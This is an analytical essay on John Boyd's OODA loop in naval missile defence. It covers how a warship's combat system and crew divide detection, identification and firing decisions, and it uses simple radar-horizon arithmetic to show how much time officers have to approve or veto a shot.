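# The OODA Loop in Naval Combat and Whether Automation Outruns Human Control

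## How a naval engagement maps onto the OODA loop

The OODA loop is a model of conflict in which each side repeatedly observes its surroundings, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed it from the 1970s onwards with air combat and then land warfare in mind. Naval officers and engineers have since used it to describe how a warship defends itself. It also supplies much of the vocabulary for a dispute about whether automated sensors and weapons now run through the loop too quickly for the people aboard to intervene. Positions in that dispute depend largely on which part of the loop people think is getting faster, so this section first describes where the loop fits a ship's work and where it fits poorly.

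A destroyer patrolling near a busy air route might detect a fast object on radar, on a heading that will bring it close to the ship. The crew doesn't know whether it is an anti-ship missile, a military jet on reconnaissance, a drone, or a civil aircraft with a faulty transponder, and the right response differs in each case.

Identifying the new contact falls to operators in the combat information center, a windowless room where they follow sensor data and control the weapons from consoles. Their screens show information from the combat system, the computers, sensors and weapon controls that keep a record of every contact around the ship and carry out engagements. The main American example is Aegis, which the US Navy has had at sea since 1983. The combat system joins successive radar echoes into a track, a continuing record of one contact's position, motion and identity, and operators mostly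 work from these tracks rather than the raw echoes. The new contact appears on their screens as a symbol with a number, course, speed, height and, for the moment, the label "unknown".

If the contact proves to be a missile, the crew has several ways of stopping it. Interceptor missiles launched from cells in the deck can destroy it at a distance. If it gets past them, the crew can use close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radars on the mount. The ship can also jam the radar in the missile's nose by transmitting radio energy that hides the ship or creates a false target, and the crew can launch decoys to draw the missile aside. Sailors call it a hard kill when a weapon destroys the missile and a soft kill when jamming or a decoy makes it miss. The difference matters if the crew has misjudged the contact, because jamming an airliner does no great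 harm if an operator then switches the jammer off.

### Boyd's loop in his own briefings

Boyd published almost nothing, but he gave more than 1,500 briefings. What people know of the loop comes largely from his slides and, more recently, from transcripts of the surviving recordings in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025).

The idea grew out of a 1970s competition between two fighter prototypes. The YF-16 beat its rival by a wide margin, although diagrams of the two aircraft's energy and manoeuvrability had predicted a close contest. Boyd attributed the difference to how quickly the YF-16 could switch from one manoeuvre to another. He then made what Brown and Osinga call a giant leap to warfare in general, arguing that a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary, or inside the adversary's time scale, so that its behaviour looks ambiguous and confuses the adversary.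 Boyd was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, but he did not define the loop in writing, and as late as 1989 he still described a plain sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

Boyd deals most fully with how forces should be run, as opposed to how they should fight, in a 1987 briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control", which appears in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. He begins with recent American failures of command, including the evacuation of Saigon and the failed hostage rescue at Desert One in Iran. He complains that the institutional response was to buy more sensors, computers and displays and tie them all into one giant system. A warship's combat information center resembles such a system. Boyd wanted to emphasise instead what the members of an organisation understand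 in common without having to say it.

This argument depends on orientation, by which Boyd means the images or impressions of the world that a person forms from genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. He ranks it as the most important part of the loop because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Each loop a person goes through also shapes the orientation they bring to the next one.

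On the destroyer, an operator who has spent a week reading warnings of an attack will interpret the new track differently from one who has spent the week identifying airliners, even though both see the same radar readings. The first operator asks for different data, reads a loss of height as the start of a dive, and is more willing to recommend firing.

Boyd drew the loop only in his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", for which he made a sketch on 28 June 1995, according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*. His drawing is much more detailed than the circle of four boxes usually attributed to him. A printing error cut off part of it in the Air University book, but Air University's *Errata* has the full version. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the unfolding results of one's own interaction with the environment. It feeds forward into orientation,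 where five elements interact: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis, which takes ideas apart and recombines them. Orientation feeds forward into decision, which Boyd also labels "hypothesis", and decision feeds forward into action, which he also labels "test". Feedback then runs back to observation.

Those second labels are helpful at sea. The officer who suspects that the fast contact is hostile has a hypothesis, and can first test it without weapons by calling the contact on the radio, turning the ship to see whether the contact turns too, or asking a nearby ship what its radar shows. Each of these is an action in Boyd's sense, and mainly produces a better observation. Launching a missile is also a test, but if the contact turns out to be an airliner, the crew learns this too late to save it.

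The 1995 drawing also has two arrows that the four-box circle leaves out. They are labelled "implicit guidance and control" and run from orientation straight to observation and straight to action. A practised person can therefore act from orientation alone, without an explicit decision, and orientation also guides where the person looks next. *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012) connects this shortcut with Boyd's earlier work. People build their concepts beforehand through a deliberate cycle, and against a thinking opponent they do best to use the implicit link as much as they can. This is why Boyd cared so much about shared training. He believed that people with different skills who go through the same varied situations come to form similar pictures, so they can act together quickly with few words.

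A combat system contains something like Boyd's shortcut. The crew can enter a doctrine statement in advance, an if-then rule that tells the system how to treat any contact that meets set conditions. When a track meets them, the system responds without anyone making a fresh decision. The resemblance is limited, because Boyd's shortcut passes through a person's orientation, which keeps changing while the person acts. A gunner with a finger on the trigger, for example, may notice something odd and hold off. A doctrine statement keeps the orientation its writers had when they wrote it. If a civil aircraft meets the conditions, the rule still applies, and only a person watching the screen can reconsider the response.

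Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, a US Army monograph, gives a plausible explanation for why the circle came to stand for all of Boyd's thought. Most of the American services adopted the four steps into their doctrine as a convenient description of command and control, and only the Marine Corps adopted the rest of his ideas. The circle works as a checklist, and most naval writing uses it that way. But it is misleading to infer from it that every action follows a decision, or that the four steps happen one at a time.

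### The engagement, step by step

Naval engineers usually speak of a kill chain, a series of tasks from finding a target to hitting it, in which failure at any one task stops the attack. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a US Naval Postgraduate School paper by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides the chain into 28 functions and assigns each to one of Boyd's phases: ten to observing, five to orienting, six to deciding and seven to acting. These functions cover attacks on chosen targets as well as defence. For a ship defending itself, seven steps are enough to show which tasks are done by people and which by machines.

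| Step | Phase of the loop | Sensors and computers | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Observe | Radar, infrared sensors and radio receivers pick up an echo or a signal | Operators choose search sectors and radar settings |
| Track | Observe, shading into orient | The combat system links echoes into one record and predicts the contact's path | Operators sort out false and duplicate tracks |
| Identify | Orient | The system sends a coded radio challenge, compares the track with known air routes, and may apply a label by doctrine statement | Operators confirm or change the label and call the contact by radio |
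| Assess threat | Orient | The system ranks tracks by how soon and how closely they will approach | The tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the combat information center, judges intent |
| Assign weapon | Decide | The system works out which weapons can reach the contact in time and proposes one | The tactical action officer or the captain accepts, changes or refuses the proposal |
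| Fire | Act | The system launches and guides the interceptor, or aims the gun | An operator gives the firing command, or the crew has left an automatic mode running |
| Assess result | Observe again | Radar follows the track to see whether it breaks up, falls or keeps coming | Officers decide whether to fire again |

The destroyer's new contact passes through these steps in minutes or less. Waves, birds and rain also return radar echoes, so the combat system opens a track only after several echoes fit a single plausible path. Identification then depends on several clues, none of which is conclusive. A friendly military aircraft should answer the coded challenge, but one with broken equipment will not. A civil flight should keep to its route and height, but pilots sometimes stray. A signal from a type of radar that only missiles carry is nearly conclusive, but the receivers may not pick it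 up, and a missile that homes on heat transmits nothing.

Threat assessment goes beyond this, since it concerns what the contact is going to do. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), the student project that the list of 28 functions comes from, describes the task as analyzing the contact's intentions from its motion and from intelligence. The computer is good at analyzing motion and can calculate to the second when the contact will pass closest to the ship. But the officer cannot tell from the path alone whether a fast jet means to attack or to take photographs, and so also draws on the morning's briefing, relations with the neighboring country, and how pilots from that air base generally behave.

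Machines do most of the detecting and tracking at the start of the sequence and most of the weapon guidance at the end. People do most of the orienting and deciding in between, from identification to the choice of weapon. Johnson and colleagues describe this division as a choice engineers make when they design a system, and say that functions that carry more risk if someone decides wrongly often need a human user. When the crew selects an automatic mode, people do their share of the orienting and deciding earlier, when officers write the rules and choose the settings.

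The seven steps fit Boyd's phases less neatly than they appear to in a table. Johnson and colleagues put identification under observing and track generation under orienting, which reverses the order on a ship's screen. They do so because their scheme follows a joint US targeting cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) in which staff establish what a thing is before they track it. By Boyd's own definition, though, identification clearly belongs under orienting, since it means interpreting what the sensors detect. Tracking appears in three of their four phases: crews generate tracks while orienting, maintain them while deciding, and track their own weapon while acting. Damage assessment also appears twice, with damage detected at the start of the list and evaluated at the end.

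This may be an untidy classification or, more charitably, a sign that the phases do overlap. The ship's sensors and crew keep observing while decisions are made. While the tactical action officer considers a contact, the radar updates its track, other operators work on other tracks, and the list of available weapons changes with the geometry. Johnson and colleagues also describe finding and fixing as continuous, with tracking starting anew for each object the sensors detect and only the objects that look threatening going any further. Their list includes "determine time available" among the functions of deciding, so a crew short of time must use some of it to work out how much remains.

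### Loops inside loops

A ship under attack runs many OODA loops at once, at very different speeds, and the Phalanx gun's is the fastest. One radar on the mount searches while another tracks the target and, once the gun is firing, the outgoing shells. The mount's computer measures how far the shells are passing from the target and corrects the aim, repeating this throughout a burst that lasts seconds. All four of Boyd's phases have a counterpart here, although orientation is reduced to stored criteria, such as how fast and how directly a contact must be approaching before the gun treats it as a target. Each correction is too fast for any sailor to take part in, but the crew controls whether the gun may start firing and whether it may continue.

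The gun's loop runs inside the ship's loop, which takes minutes if the crew is lucky enough to detect the threat at long range. The ship's loop consists of the seven steps, and the gun is one of the weapons that officers can assign within it. The ship's loop runs inside the fleet's, in which an admiral's staff spends hours deciding where each ship should be, which ship covers which sector, whether the ships should transmit with their radars or stay silent, and how likely an attack is. Together with higher headquarters, the staff also passes on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom the crews may use force.

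The loops affect one another. A slower loop supplies much of a faster loop's orientation. By the time the radar picks up the fast contact, staff officers have already influenced how the destroyer's crew will interpret it, by telling them to expect missiles from that coast or by failing to tell them about a new civil air route. The crew has done the same for the gun by choosing its mode. The faster loop, in turn, supplies the slower one with observations and limits what it can do. Once a destroyer has fired most of its interceptors, the fleet has fewer options, even if the admiral's staff has not yet heard.

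This arrangement makes it risky to infer from the speed of one loop that people are absent from all of them. People can control the gun without taking part in its corrections, provided someone in the ship's loop has enough time and information to switch it on or off for good reasons. Officers may lack that time or may be looking at the wrong track, but these are problems in the ship's loop, and timing the gun will not reveal them.

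Naval automation also developed in a different order from the one in general accounts. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) divides the history of the loop into a human-driven past, a technology-augmented present that took shape in the 2010s, and an AI-driven future in which machines decide with limited human oversight. He gives missile defence as an example of the present stage. This sequence may be about right for air forces and armies, but at sea a narrow version of the third stage arrived before most of the second. Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, could search, track and open fire without further orders, though it used fixed criteria and none of the machine learning that Raska has in mind.

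### Three ways of shortening a loop

Officials who promote automation promise to shorten the loop, which critics fear. "Shortening the loop" can mean at least three different changes, which have different consequences for the crew.

A navy can speed up the processing, so that the same people take the same steps but the radar, computers and data links finish sooner. Suppose the destroyer's combat system used to need twenty seconds to produce a firm track and now needs ten. The last useful moment to fire has not changed, because it depends on the speeds of the missile and the interceptor. Shortening the loop in this way therefore lengthens the officer's decision window (the time between the first moment a firing decision is possible and the last moment it is useful) and gives the officer ten more seconds to think.

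A navy can also remove human steps. A doctrine statement can label tracks that an operator used to label, or the system can fire unless a supervisor stops it, instead of waiting for approval. The risk depends on which step is removed. If software labels a scheduled airliner as harmless while it flies its usual route, the operator has more attention for unfamiliar contacts. Automating the decision to fire is riskier because no later step can correct a mistake. Removing a person does not always save time, either. If the interceptor cannot reach the contact until it comes closer, the launch happens at the same moment whether approval is instant or takes half a minute.

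Boyd's concern was to act faster than the opponent, which a side can also achieve by slowing the opponent down. In "Organic Design" he describes reducing one's own friction (the confusion and delay that beset any force in war) while magnifying the adversary's, to stretch out the adversary's time. A fleet does this when it keeps its radars silent, sends a decoy group in another direction, or jams the aircraft searching for it. The enemy's staff then has to observe and orient all over again. The fleet gains this advantage without speeding up its own computers or taking any decisions away from its sailors.

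In an anti-ship missile attack, the contest of loops that Boyd describes is between the ship's crew and the people who launched the missiles. Those people chose the moment, the direction and the number of missiles, and they may be observing the result in order to choose again. A missile in its last miles has sensors and a little logic, and a jammer can mislead it, but it has no morale to break and no plan to revise. Against the missile itself, the crew is mostly racing to stop it before it hits.

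The three changes can occur together, and one can lead to another. If the adversary's missiles get faster, the crew loses the seconds it gained from better processing, and the case for removing a human step looks stronger. We can learn little about human control from a report that a new system has shortened the loop until we know whether it shortened the machine's part, the human part or neither.

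### Speed, delay and the quality of orientation

The most common criticism of the OODA loop is that it overrates speed. A crew that decides quickly from a wrong picture reaches the wrong result sooner, and a ship that fires early at a decoy has one fewer interceptor for the missile behind it. In the popular reading of the loop, the side that completes it faster wins, so any pause for checking helps the enemy. Many people in authority have read Boyd more or less this way. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption*, quotes General Charles Krulak, who said that the Marines had learned from Boyd about "compressing time, using time as an ally".

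Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied command and control, argued in 2005 that the loop as usually drawn leaves out delay. It presents faster decisions as the way to act faster, but much of the time in any real operation passes after the commander has decided: between the order and its first effect, while the effect develops, and before news of it arrives. Brehmer's alternative, the dynamic OODA loop, replaces Boyd's boxes with the functions a command system has to perform, including collecting information, making sense of it and planning. The loop then runs from orders through military activity and friction to effects in the world, and back through sensors to the people in command.

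The revision, which includes delays, suits a ship rather well. After the officer approves the shot, the interceptor has to leave its cell, turn over and fly out to meet the contact. Then the radar has to distinguish a wrecked missile from a damaged one among the falling pieces. Deciding faster does not shorten any of these steps. The delays also affect which decision is sensible, a problem that a diagram without them does not show. If there will be no time for a second shot once the result of the first is known, the crew may have to fire two interceptors at the start, with less information than they would have liked.

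Boyd's defenders have a good answer to the charge about speed. Brown and Osinga point out that his stated aim was to reduce the adversary's capacity to adapt while improving one's own, and that he regularly listed variety, harmony and initiative alongside rapidity. Even in his tactical advice, he calls for action that is less conspicuous and more irregular as well as quicker. In "Organic Design" he warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and disorder on one's own side. Raska also reads him as a theorist who saw the advantage in disrupting the adversary's orientation, not in speed alone.

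*Speed versus Quickness* illustrates the reply with a contest between A and B. B's loops are inherently faster, but B acts in the wrong direction, to A's advantage. On this account, Boyd would say that A had the quicker loop because A controlled the pace and shape of events. But if "quicker" means "in control of events", the claim that the quicker side wins is close to true by definition, and no battle could count against it. It seems better to keep the word's ordinary meaning and say that B was faster but losing. B had not necessarily lost, since the essay allows that its speed might let it recover if A failed to press its advantage.

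The critics' emphasis on speed has a basis in Boyd's own work. His slides on air combat from the 1970s explicitly recommend a faster tempo, and the last one concludes that "he who can handle the quickest rate of change survives". The word "handle" leaves room for orientation, but a fighter pilot in the audience could understandably have focused on "quickest". The defence is right about the later briefings, and mostly right about Boyd's considered view. It does not answer Brehmer's complaint, however, because the 1995 drawing has many feedback arrows but gives no duration for any of them.

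Boyd's survey of military history, "Patterns of Conflict", does not cover maritime strategy or air warfare, so others have applied his ideas to naval combat. Brown and Osinga offer some guidance by separating the levels of war. At the tactical level, a side can succeed by turning information into appropriate action faster than its adversary, as in aerial combat. Rapid looping matters less at the strategic level, where the intervals are longer and an organisation has more ways to recover.

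A destroyer with a missile inbound is at the far tactical end of that range. A correct decision is useless if it comes too late to fire effectively, and to that extent advocates of speed are right about ship defence. But speed does not prevent misidentification. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter. A staff choosing targets ashore over several hours can make the same kind of mistake, but it usually has time to check again because no approaching missile sets its deadline.

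## How much time an engagement leaves for a decision

The destroyer's decision window runs from when the combat system has a track firm enough to fire on until the last moment an interceptor can launch and still meet the missile far enough from the ship. The radar's height and the missile's speed determine most of the window's length, but some of it depends on choices that the navy and the crew make in advance.

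### Where the window opens and closes

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides low, distant objects from a ship. Designers of sea-skimming anti-ship missiles take advantage of this. The missiles descend to within a few metres of the surface and "may go undetected until very close to the target", according to *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), a National Research Council study of the US Navy's defences.

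The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can detect such a missile, in kilometres, is about

D = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The formula comes from simple geometry. A straight line from height h just touches the surface of a sphere at a distance of √(2rh), where r is the sphere's radius. The atmosphere bends a radar beam slightly downwards, so it reaches a little further than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which turns the expression into 4.12√h once the heights are in metres. The first term is the distance from the antenna to the point where the beam grazes the sea, and the second is the distance from there to the missile. RF Essentials, an engineering website, uses a longer version of the same formula and gets a first term of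 22.6 km for an antenna 30 m up.

The closing moment depends on how far from the ship the crew wants to hit the missile. Call that distance R. An interceptor with an average speed u takes R/u seconds to get there, and in that time the missile, at speed v, covers a further vR/u. When the interceptor leaves the ship, then, the missile must still be at least

R + vR/u = R(1 + v/u)

away. Between the horizon and this last useful firing range, the missile covers D − R(1 + v/u) at speed v. The combat system uses some of that time, p, to form a firm track and work out how to hit it. The rest is the decision window:

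window = (D − R(1 + v/u))/v − p

### A slow missile and a fast one

If the radar is 20 m above the sea and the missile flies at 5 m, the radar horizon is about 27.6 km away. This example also assumes that the crew wants to hit the missile at least 2 km from the ship, interceptors average 800 m/s, and the system needs 10 seconds for processing. The inputs are round numbers for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real ship.

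A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 92 seconds to fly from the horizon to the ship. The ship's last useful chance to fire comes when the missile is 2.75 km away, about 9 seconds before impact. Processing takes another 10 seconds, which leaves the officers about 73 seconds to decide.

A missile at 900 m/s reaches the ship in 31 seconds. It also travels further while the interceptor is in flight, so the last useful firing range grows to 4.25 km. This leaves about 16 seconds to decide. Tripling the missile's speed has cut the decision time by more than a factor of four, mainly because processing still takes 10 seconds, which is now a third of the flight instead of a ninth.

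The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have fired cruise missiles at ships. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) estimates that these missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h, or about 300 m/s. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian missile with a much faster last stage, the SS-N-27 "Sizzler". That stage flies some 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, which is between 800 and 900 m/s, depending on whether RANE meant statute or nautical miles.

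The formula assumes that the missile keeps a constant speed, so it can overestimate the window for one that accelerates, such as the Sizzler. If a missile crosses the horizon at 300 m/s and accelerates to 900 m/s for its last 16 km, the real window is about 42 seconds. Going by the speed on the screen, the crew would at first expect 73.

### The second shot and the veto

Interceptors sometimes miss, so a crew wants time to fire again. In the tactic analysts call shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires a salvo, checks whether it worked, and fires another if necessary. Atkinson and Kress note in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* that a defender may have several opportunities to do this when threats come from long range.

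The second shot moves the deadline for the first one. Suppose the crew needs 5 seconds to check the result. Against the slow missile, the second interceptor must leave by the time the missile is at 2.75 km. The first interceptor must therefore reach the missile at least 5 seconds earlier, when it is still 4.25 km away, and to do that it has to leave when the missile is at about 5.8 km. In general, the first shot must leave by the time the missile is at

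(R(1 + v/u) + vc)(1 + v/u)

where c is the time for the check. The slow missile now leaves a window of about 63 seconds, so a second chance costs the officers 10 of their 73 seconds. For the fast missile, the first shot has to leave at 18.6 km. The missile gets there about 10 seconds after crossing the horizon, just as the combat system finishes its processing, and the window is about zero.

The National Research Council described the same pattern in 2001. It plotted missiles by speed, height and strength of radar echo, and found regions where a ship could fire twice, once or not at all. Some missiles already in service were designed for the region that allows only one shot. One of the improvements the study called for, the Evolved Sea Sparrow interceptor, has since entered service, so the boundaries between the regions have moved, but the regions still exist for the same reason.

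If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting and the misses are unrelated, a second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile to 91 per cent. But firing early enough to allow a second shot leaves less time to stop the first launch if the target is harmless. If the combat system is set to fire unless a person intervenes, that time is the supervisor's veto window. A system that launches as soon as it has a firing solution leaves no time for a veto before launch, however slow the missile. One that waits until the last moment that still allows two shots leaves 63 seconds against the slow missile and none against the fast one. Waiting until the last moment that allows a single shot leaves 73 seconds against the slow missile and 16 against the fast one.

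The length of the veto window is therefore partly a design choice, and largely so against slow missiles. Even if a ship plans three successive shots at the slow missile, it has about 48 seconds before it must fire the first. A navy that sets its system to fire immediately in that situation gives up this time for some other benefit, perhaps to destroy the missile further from the ship or to be ready for another one behind it.

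A crew can also avoid the trade-off by firing two interceptors together. Against the fast missile, this keeps nearly all of the 16 seconds and, if the misses are still independent, the same 91 per cent chance of a hit. But it always uses two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 1.3 at these odds, and a ship cannot easily reload its cells at sea.

These choices bear on a recent proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues that the law should require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It exempts the interception of incoming weapons, on the ground that the time available is "a function of physics, not doctrine". That is right for its main examples, such as the systems that protect a tank from a rocket within milliseconds, but only half right for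 ships. Physics fixes the last useful moment, but the number of shots, the distance R and the moment of launch depend on doctrine. The example ship could pause for five seconds against the slow missile without losing anything, but against the fast one it would lose its second shot. The exemption treats the two cases alike. A rule that distinguished them would be harder to write, since a crew may not know at first how fast the missile will end up flying.

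### What lengthens the window and what shortens it

The table gives the decision window in seconds when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. "None" means the last useful moment passes before the system is ready.

| Change | 300 m/s, one shot | 300 m/s, two shots | 900 m/s, one shot | 900 m/s, two shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73 | 63 | 16 | 0 |
| Radar at 40 m instead of 20 m | 98 | 88 | 24 | 9 |
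| Another radar supplies a track from 60 km | 181 | 171 | 52 | 36 |
| Processing takes 5 s instead of 10 s | 78 | 68 | 21 | 5 |
| Interceptors average 1,600 m/s | 74 | 67 | 17 | 7 |
| Hit no nearer than 5 km | 59 | 44 | 9 | None |
| First detection at 16 km | 34 | 24 | 3 | None |

Doubling an interceptor's speed gives the crew only about one more second to decide when they plan a single shot, because the interceptor's flight is already short. The gain is larger when the crew wants two shots at a fast missile, because they must then leave time for two flights.

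Earlier detection makes by far the largest difference. A taller mast helps somewhat, but because of the square root in the horizon formula, each extra metre adds less range than the one before, and mounting a heavy radar too high makes the ship unstable. From an aircraft at 3,000 m, the horizon for a missile at 5 m is about 235 km away. Even if the ship fires no earlier, the aircraft's radar lets the officers know about the missile for longer before they fire, provided a data link passes them the track quickly and the track is reliable enough for the combat system to use. In the table's 60 km case, the crew still fires its first shot at the fast missile at 18.6 km, well within the view of the ship's own radar.

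Osborn's *Ocean Warrior Defenses* reports that a US commander in the Red Sea in 2024 found carrier-launched fighters valuable as airborne sensors that helped warships detect and track incoming missiles and drones. But height alone is not enough, because a radar looking down at a coast also receives echoes from the land. In 2001 the National Research Council judged the radar on the Navy's E-2C surveillance aircraft inadequate for finding cruise missiles over land.

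A crew can also get warning from the enemy's habits. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his crews would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and then face a missile attack five or ten minutes later (transcript in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). A crew that has noticed the pattern can call the captain, clear the deck and check its settings before there is a missile to detect. This doesn't change the formula's result, but it leaves the crew less to do inside the window.

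Late detection shortens the time to decide. The strait at the southern end of the Red Sea is 20 miles wide, according to the same transcript, so a ship in mid-channel is about 16 km from either shore. A missile fired from the nearest beach starts well inside the radar horizon. In this case, shown in the last row of the table, the slow missile leaves 34 seconds to decide and the fast one leaves 3.

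A missile launched in the open sea can also appear late. Layers of moist air over the water can bend the radar beam more or less than usual, and reflections from the surface can cancel the echo at some distances, so the ship may detect the same missile several kilometres sooner or later on different days. Each kilometre of lost detection range shortens the warning by 3.3 seconds for the slow missile and by 1.1 seconds for the fast one, which leaves less time to begin with.

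Radar also picks up clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves, land, dust and weather. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer captain describes long lines on the display that look like something coming at the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Operators learn to dismiss them. "Sometimes you'll drop clutter so routinely that you could end up dropping a missile", he says. Crews can reduce the problem by adjusting the radar for the local sand, temperature and humidity, but they have to do this correctly and keep doing it as conditions change.

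When several missiles arrive at once, officers have less time to consider each one. If four slow missiles cross the horizon together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has about 18 of the 73 seconds for each. With four fast missiles, the officer has 4 seconds for each. The officer could instead make a single decision for the whole group, which saves time but means looking at each track less closely. This is tempting if all four come from the same launch site, but it is dangerous if a friendly aircraft is flying among them. The former captain in Ziezulewicz describes checking identities as hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with fifteen, and "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones.

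Mixed attacks of this kind are no longer rare. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, said that on 7 May 2026 Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and that none of the ships was hit. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that one destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles over its whole deployment. The time available for each decision depends on how many arrived together, which that total does not show.

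### Ballistic and hypersonic weapons

If only the weapon's speed changes in the example, the decision time for a single shot falls to zero at about 2,050 m/s, or six times the speed of sound. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe a similar compression, with cycle times approaching zero for crews defending against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They would prefer operators to approve actions actively, but accept that this may not be possible when there is almost no time left.

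But weapons that fast generally fly much higher than 5 m. A radar 20 m above the sea has a clear line of sight to an object 20 km up from about 600 km away, so the curve of the earth hardly matters. The time for a decision depends instead on how far away the radar can detect a small object, how far out and how high the interceptors can reach, and whether the weapon manoeuvres on the way down.

The same applies to anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb steeply and then fall on the target. European Security & Defence's *Sinking feeling* (2023) names three Chinese types, the DF-21D, DF-26 and YJ-21, which add to the cruise missiles that are already widespread. The Houthis were the first to use anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat, and the best-known public figures for a ship's reaction time come from the crews who faced them.

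### Reaction times from the Red Sea

In the *60 Minutes* broadcast of February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that anti-ship ballistic missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour and that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason gave the same estimate and added that his ship could detect the missiles one to two minutes out. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that three months later Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney put the whole process at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". He said that in that time the crew establishes that the missile is inbound and that the ship's weapons can reach it, and makes sure that no one is out on deck.

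At Cooper's speed of about 1,340 m/s, one minute's warning means detecting the missile at about 80 km. If the crew wants to hit it no nearer than 20 km, the formula leaves about 10 seconds for a decision, using the interceptor and processing figures from the worked example. That agrees with what the captains said, but the agreement depends on choosing 20 km. With two minutes' warning, the crew would have about 70 seconds, far more than any of the captains mentioned.

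One explanation is that the officers were describing different things. Smith spoke of the seconds he gets "as the captain", which suggests the time left to him after the watch team has done its work. Robertson's "start to finish" sounds more like the time a practised crew takes, which may be less than the time it has. Neither figure is a measurement, and officers speaking to reporters would not reveal their ship's true detection range. The remarks are good evidence that captains decide within seconds, but weaker evidence that they had no more time available.

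The published figures also concern ballistic missiles, so they don't show how much time a crew has against a sea-skimming missile. The nearest thing to a check for sea-skimmers is an incident in January 2024, when USS Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was about five seconds from the ship. By the formula, the crew would have had more than a minute to decide on a first shot if the radar had detected the missile at the horizon. Late detection, a failed earlier shot or a slow decision would each explain the difference.

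The formula also leaves out the weapons' limits. Interceptors need some distance to launch, turn and start guiding, so they have a minimum range. In June 2025 the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner used an interceptor to hit a drone less than a mile away, and only then found a second drone close behind it. The second drone was already too near for missiles, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), and the ship's 5-inch gun stopped it a few hundred feet away. A crew may also lack the radar capacity to guide several interceptors at once. Jamming and decoys also have to be used by a certain time, which may be earlier or later than the last useful shot.

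More important for human control, the window measures only how long a decision can wait, not how quickly people can judge what they see or whether the information they need will arrive in time. Both can be problems even when the window is long. An officer in Ziezulewicz says that a missile launched from Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". The former destroyer captain describes an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the carrier. He would at first take it for a friendly F-18, but a drone can appear at the same bearing and range, somewhat lower, and operators or the radar sometimes swap the two tracks. An aircraft at that height comes over a destroyer's radar horizon about 246 km away and takes some 23 minutes to arrive, but the crew could have most of that time and still fire on the wrong track.

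## The human checks, from the rules of engagement to the abort command

People make only the last of their choices about a shot during the decision window. Before a missile crosses the radar horizon, engineers have decided what the officers' screens will show, an admiral's staff has passed down the rules of engagement, and the captain has chosen how much the combat system may do on its own. A different choice at any of these points could prevent a wrong shot. People have days or years to make the early checks, but they make them before anyone has seen the target. The late checks concern a particular track and last minutes or seconds.

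### Who can order a ship to fire

The commanding officer is responsible for every shot the ship fires and can approve or stop any engagement. Captains cannot be on duty at all hours, so they authorise a few trained officers to stand watch as tactical action officer and to fire when there is no time to call the captain. The air-warfare coordinator works under the tactical action officer and handles the air side of the fight: which tracks need attention, which aircraft to send for a closer look, and which weapon to recommend. Identification operators cannot order a launch, but everyone above them relies on the labels they give the tracks.

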